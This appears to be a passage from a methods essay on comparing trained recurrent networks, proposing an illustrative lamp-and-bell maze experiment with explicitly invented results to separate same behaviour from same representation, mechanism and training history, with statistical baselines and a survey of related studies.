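Most studies measure only one or two kinds of sameness, and they use different tasks and networks. If one study finds different mechanisms and another finds different representations, the two results don't show whether the same agents would differ in both ways. Answering that requires measuring all four kinds of sameness on the same agents. The design below is an illustration, and its results are invented.

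### A maze with a lamp and a bell

An agent walks down a corridor of four to eight squares and turns left or right at the end. At the entrance, a lamp lights up briefly on one side. On the way, a bell may ring once. Food is on the lamp's side unless the bell rings, in which case it is on the other side. The agent sees only its current square, so it has to remember the signals. Each agent is a recurrent network with 16 hidden neurons.

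An agent can solve this task in at least two ways. A *storing* agent remembers the lamp's side and whether the bell has rung, then combines the two facts at the junction. A *switching* agent remembers only which way to turn, and reverses it when the bell rings. Both make the same choices in training. But if the bell rings twice, the switching agent reverses twice and turns towards the lamp's side, while the storing agent turns away from it.

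A corridor of *L* squares allows 2(*L* + 1) different walks, because the lamp has two positions and the bell can ring on any square or not at all. That makes 70 walks in total, few enough to test all of them.

Training has three lessons. In the lamp lesson, the bell never rings. In the bell lesson, the lamp is always on the left. In the final lesson, both vary. The standard curriculum starts with the lamp lesson, and the other starts with the bell lesson.

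### Five groups of agents

The researcher trains 20 reference agents on the standard curriculum, each from different starting weights. Each reference agent has five counterparts, one per group, which makes 20 families of six agents.

| Group | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | The whole training history, and therefore choices, representation and mechanism | Nothing, if the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly |
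| New data order | Starting weights and order of lessons | Choices, representation, mechanism and the path through training |
| New starting weights | Order of lessons and sequence of mazes | Choices, representation, mechanism and the path through training |
| Other curriculum | Starting weights and final lesson | Choices, representation, mechanism and the path through the earlier lessons |
| Imitation | Choices, as far as the imitation succeeds | Representation and mechanism, with a different history throughout |

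Because an agent's actions affect what it sees next, "new data order" means a new seed for both the mazes and the sampling of actions. Changing the curriculum also changes the data order, so the curriculum's effect is the difference between the "other curriculum" and "new data order" groups.

The imitation copies learn only to reproduce a reference agent's action probabilities. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) points out that a student trained on a teacher's outputs has to work out for itself how to do the task. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) discusses evidence that students can reproduce a teacher's predictions using different mechanisms.

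The copies start from new weights to guard against subliminal learning, which Kitkana and Arora demonstrated in digit classifiers that shared starting weights. New weights may weaken this effect without eliminating it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained small language models on numbers written by a teacher that preferred a particular animal. The table shows how many students developed a stronger preference than every control, and how much the preference typically rose in those students.

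| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all of a student's weights, which contradicts Nief and colleagues' claim that the effect depends on LoRA.

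### The order of work

1. **Fix the behavioural margin.** Before training, the researcher decides that two agents match if their action probabilities never differ by more than 0.05 at any step of the 70 walks. Equal success rates would be too loose. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites six runs of one AI agent whose success rates were within 1.4 percentage points of each other, although the runs solved partly different problems.

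2. **Match pairs.** The researcher compares each counterpart with its reference agent after a fixed number of training steps. Stopping at the first checkpoint that meets the margin, as Mutlu did, could catch two agents whose scores happen to cross. The researcher also reports how many pairs fail to match. Matching comes before the internal comparisons because, according to *From Plato to Aristotle*, how well the representations of agents with different seeds agree can depend on the policies the agents reach.

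3. **Score representations.** The researcher records the hidden state on the last corridor square and calculates CKA. Linear probes then try to read the lamp's side, training on four corridor lengths and testing on the fifth. If walks with and without the bell have equal weight, the probes should succeed on a storing agent and stay at chance on a purely switching one.

4. **Intervene.** The researcher uses distributed alignment search to find a part of the hidden state that holds the lamp's side, then swaps that part between walks of equal length. Suppose the lamp is on the left and the bell is silent in one walk, while the lamp is on the right and the bell rings in the other. Both walks call for a left turn. Moving the second walk's lamp value into the first should make a storing agent turn right. A switching agent has the same memory in both walks, so the swap changes nothing. Over all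 combinations, an agent with no separate memory of the lamp should score about 50%.

5. **Compare histories.** The researcher tests whether agents with the same curriculum resemble one another more than agents with different curricula. Copies of the agents then learn a new rule, such as ignoring the bell, to show whether they respond alike to further training. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for networks with different seeds and training settings. It accepts that the results apply only to the training changes and time spans tested.

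6. **Test outside the training distribution.** The researcher rings the bell twice and lengthens the corridor to 16 squares. Such tests can expose differences that familiar inputs hide. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, one network remembered a pulse through oscillating activity. Its output was normal in the training range, but with larger pulses and longer delays the output oscillated too.

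### Reference points for the scores

A CKA of 0.80 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated agents would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the expected score for unrelated representations is above zero and rises with the ratio of neurons to inputs. If activity varies equally in all directions, its analysis implies that with 70 walks as inputs, chance CKA would be about 0.19 for 16 neurons and about 0.48 for 64.

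To find this baseline for real activity, the researcher keeps one agent's matrix fixed and shuffles the order of the walks in the other's. With 199 shuffles and a 5% significance level, the threshold τ is the 190th-lowest of the 200 scores, including the original. Gröger and colleagues set scores below τ to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect match stays at 1:

calibrated score = max[0, (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ)]

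If τ is 0.25, the correction lowers a raw score of 0.60 to 0.47. A researcher who searches several layers for the best match has to repeat that search for every shuffle. When Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to vision and language models, most of the apparent convergence in CKA disappeared, though inputs that were neighbours in one model still tended to be neighbours in another.

Shuffling tests only whether two agents are related at all. Untrained networks are a stricter reference, because they process the same walks and may resemble each other for that reason alone. The two untrained networks need different starting weights, or they would be identical.

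At the other end of the scale, the researcher compares each agent with itself. CKA between two identical recordings is always 1, but results from probes and interventions can change when the researcher repeats the fit from a different random start, and that variation sets the noise level. Huang and colleagues similarly split each network's recordings in two and compared the halves. They also renumbered each network's neurons and confirmed that their weight distance still matched the renumbered network to the original.

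The third reference is the score for pairs with the same history. In *FlowGenesis* (2026), networks that started at different sizes and learned to classify pictures of clothing had a CKA between 0.883 and 0.893. Networks that started at the same size and differed only in their seed scored between 0.870 and 0.906, so the first group's gap from a perfect score is not evidence that starting size had an effect.

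### Why the agent is the statistical unit

Twenty agents form 190 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. If one agent's training run goes wrong, it affects all 19 pairs that include that agent. Treating the 190 scores as separate evidence would make the result look far more certain than it is.

The same applies to the ReSi benchmark, which *From Layers to Networks* describes as computing correlations over all pairs of networks. Ten networks give 45 pairs but come from only ten training runs. The correlation is a valid description of those networks, but its margin of error should be calculated by resampling networks rather than pairs.

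*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) notes that Huang and colleagues' three measures of variation are defined only for groups of networks. These measures describe what a training recipe tends to produce, so estimating them requires many training runs.

In the maze experiment, comparing each counterpart only with its own reference agent gives at most one score per family in each group. The 20 families are independent, so the researcher can analyse each group's scores with standard methods for independent data. Agents in the same family are not independent, because some share starting weights and each imitation copy learns from its reference agent.

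Testing for a trace of the curriculum requires comparisons between families. Suppose all 20 pairs in the "other curriculum" group match. The researcher takes these 40 agents and compares every two that belong to different families, which gives 380 pairs with the same curriculum and 380 with different curricula. The test statistic is

*T* = mean similarity with the same curriculum − mean similarity with different curricula

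The researcher then flips a coin for each family and swaps the curriculum labels of its two agents if it lands heads. The similarity scores stay the same, but each relabelling changes which pairs count as having the same curriculum. After 9,999 relabellings, the researcher calculates *p* with the same formula as in the test for common starting weights. Shuffling the 760 pair scores directly would be wrong because it would ignore that each agent appears in 38 of them.

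The number of families limits how strong the evidence can be. Four families give 24 pairs but only 16 ways of assigning the labels. Swapping every label gives the same *T* as swapping none, so *p* can't be lower than 2/16, or 0.125, however large the difference is. Getting *p* below 0.05 requires at least six families.

### Six possible dissociations

Four kinds of sameness form six pairs. The table has one row for each pair, with "history" meaning the order of lessons.

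| Inequality | Instrument | Control | Result that would show a dissociation | Likeliest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choices, different representation | Probe for the lamp's side, and CKA | "New data order" pairs and untrained networks | The probe works on only one agent of a matched pair | An idle or rescaled neuron lowers CKA without changing the information |
| Same choices, different mechanism | Lamp swap | Untrained networks | The swap works in only one agent of a matched pair | The search missed the right rotation in the other agent |
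| Same choices, different history | Action probabilities on all 70 walks | Exact reruns | Agents with different curricula match at the planned endpoint | The match is brief and disappears with more training |
| Same representation, different mechanism | Probe and lamp swap | Repeated fits | The probe works on both agents, but the swap works in only one | The swap changed an idle copy of the lamp's side |
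| Same history, different representation | Probe and CKA on "new data order" pairs | Exact reruns | Reruns match, but "new data order" pairs differ | Noise in fitting the probe |
| Same mechanism, different history | Lamp values transplanted between agents with different curricula | Untrained networks | Transplants work in both directions | The map between the agents does part of the task |

### A worked verdict

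Suppose the experiment gives the results below. The last three columns include only matched pairs. The lamp swap "works" if its accuracy is at least 90% and "fails" if it is at most 60%, and no agent falls in between.

| Group | Matched pairs | Mean CKA with the reference agent | Swap works in only one agent | Different turns after two bells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
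| New data order | 18 of 20 | 0.81 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| New starting weights | 18 of 20 | 0.77 | 3 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Other curriculum | 18 of 20 | 0.78 | 13 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Imitation | 20 of 20 | 0.70 | 9 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The exact reruns match on every measure, so any differences in the other groups come from training. In the "other curriculum" group, 13 pairs make the same choices on all 70 walks but differ in whether the lamp swap works. Before calling this a dissociation, the researcher repeats the search for the lamp's side in the agents where the swap failed. If accuracy stays near 50%, those agents probably don't keep a separate memory of the lamp. One well-checked pair is enough to show that agents can make the same choices through different mechanisms.

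Attributing the difference to the curriculum requires more evidence, because changing only the data order also changed the mechanism in two pairs. Suppose 16 families have matched pairs in both groups. In 11 of them, the mechanism differs only under the other curriculum, and in one it differs only under the new data order. In the other four, both groups give the same result. If the curriculum had no effect, each of the 12 families where the groups disagree would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 1, in either direction, would have a probability of 0.006. This result would therefore support the conclusion that the curriculum affected the mechanism.

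The result for geometry is inconclusive. Mean CKA is 0.03 lower under the other curriculum than under the new data order. Suppose the 90% interval for this difference over the 16 families runs from −0.01 to 0.07, and the researcher had fixed an equivalence margin of 0.05. The interval includes both zero and values above 0.05, so the data establish neither an effect nor equivalence. If the true difference is 0.03, the interval would have to be half as wide to fit within the margin, which would take at least four times as many families.

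Nine of the 20 imitation copies also differ from their reference agents in the swap test, so copying the choices didn't reliably pass on the mechanism. The test with two bells supports the swap results, since most pairs that agree in training but differ in mechanism should turn in different directions on it. It also limits the claim of matching behaviour to walks with at most one bell.

### Studies that come closest

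Several published studies measure three or more relevant properties on the same networks, but none combines interventions with controlled training histories.

| Study | What it measures on the same networks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Errors on longer trials, geometry, dynamics and weights | Matching of individual choices, interventions and different curricula |
| Mikulik and colleagues | Behaviour, maps between internal states, and behaviour during training | Interventions to establish mechanism, and different curricula |
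| *Charting and navigating the space of solutions* | Activity, simplified dynamics and responses outside the training range | Interventions on activity and controlled histories |
| Qian and Pehlevan | Task performance, geometry and dynamics | Differences that arise without a penalty for similarity |
| Mutlu | Accuracy, individual answers, geometry, probes and task order | Interventions, pairs with the same task order, and agents that act over many steps |

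Huang and colleagues ran the largest study, using about 68,000 GPU hours. They treat networks with similar training error as equivalent, and they suggest extending the work to tasks with several qualitatively different solutions. The lamp-and-bell maze is one such task.

Mutlu's study comes closest to the maze design on training history. It treats each pair of networks as one data point, so it still had 20 data points when Mutlu trained five probes per network. Adding same-order pairs and interventions would bring it much closer to the maze design, although its networks classify single images and have no memory.

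*Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) uses networks' weights to study their training history. It trained each recurrent network on one of two initial tasks, then on a final task that was the same for all of them, and compared their overlaps, which measure how strongly the vectors that make up the weights align. Overlaps that affect the training error converged to the same values, while those that don't affect it still differed according to the first task. Weights can therefore keep a trace of earlier training that can't be detected from the error. The comparison covers task error, weights and history, but showing whether the networks compute differently would require interventions on their activity.

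*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) is the closest experiment for agents in mazes. It compares several recurrent architectures on tasks ranging from partially observed grid mazes to video games. It also compares PPO with evolution strategies, which improve a network by trying random changes to its weights instead of following gradients. Its agents would suit the five-group design, but the study doesn't separate the effects of starting weights, data order and curriculum.
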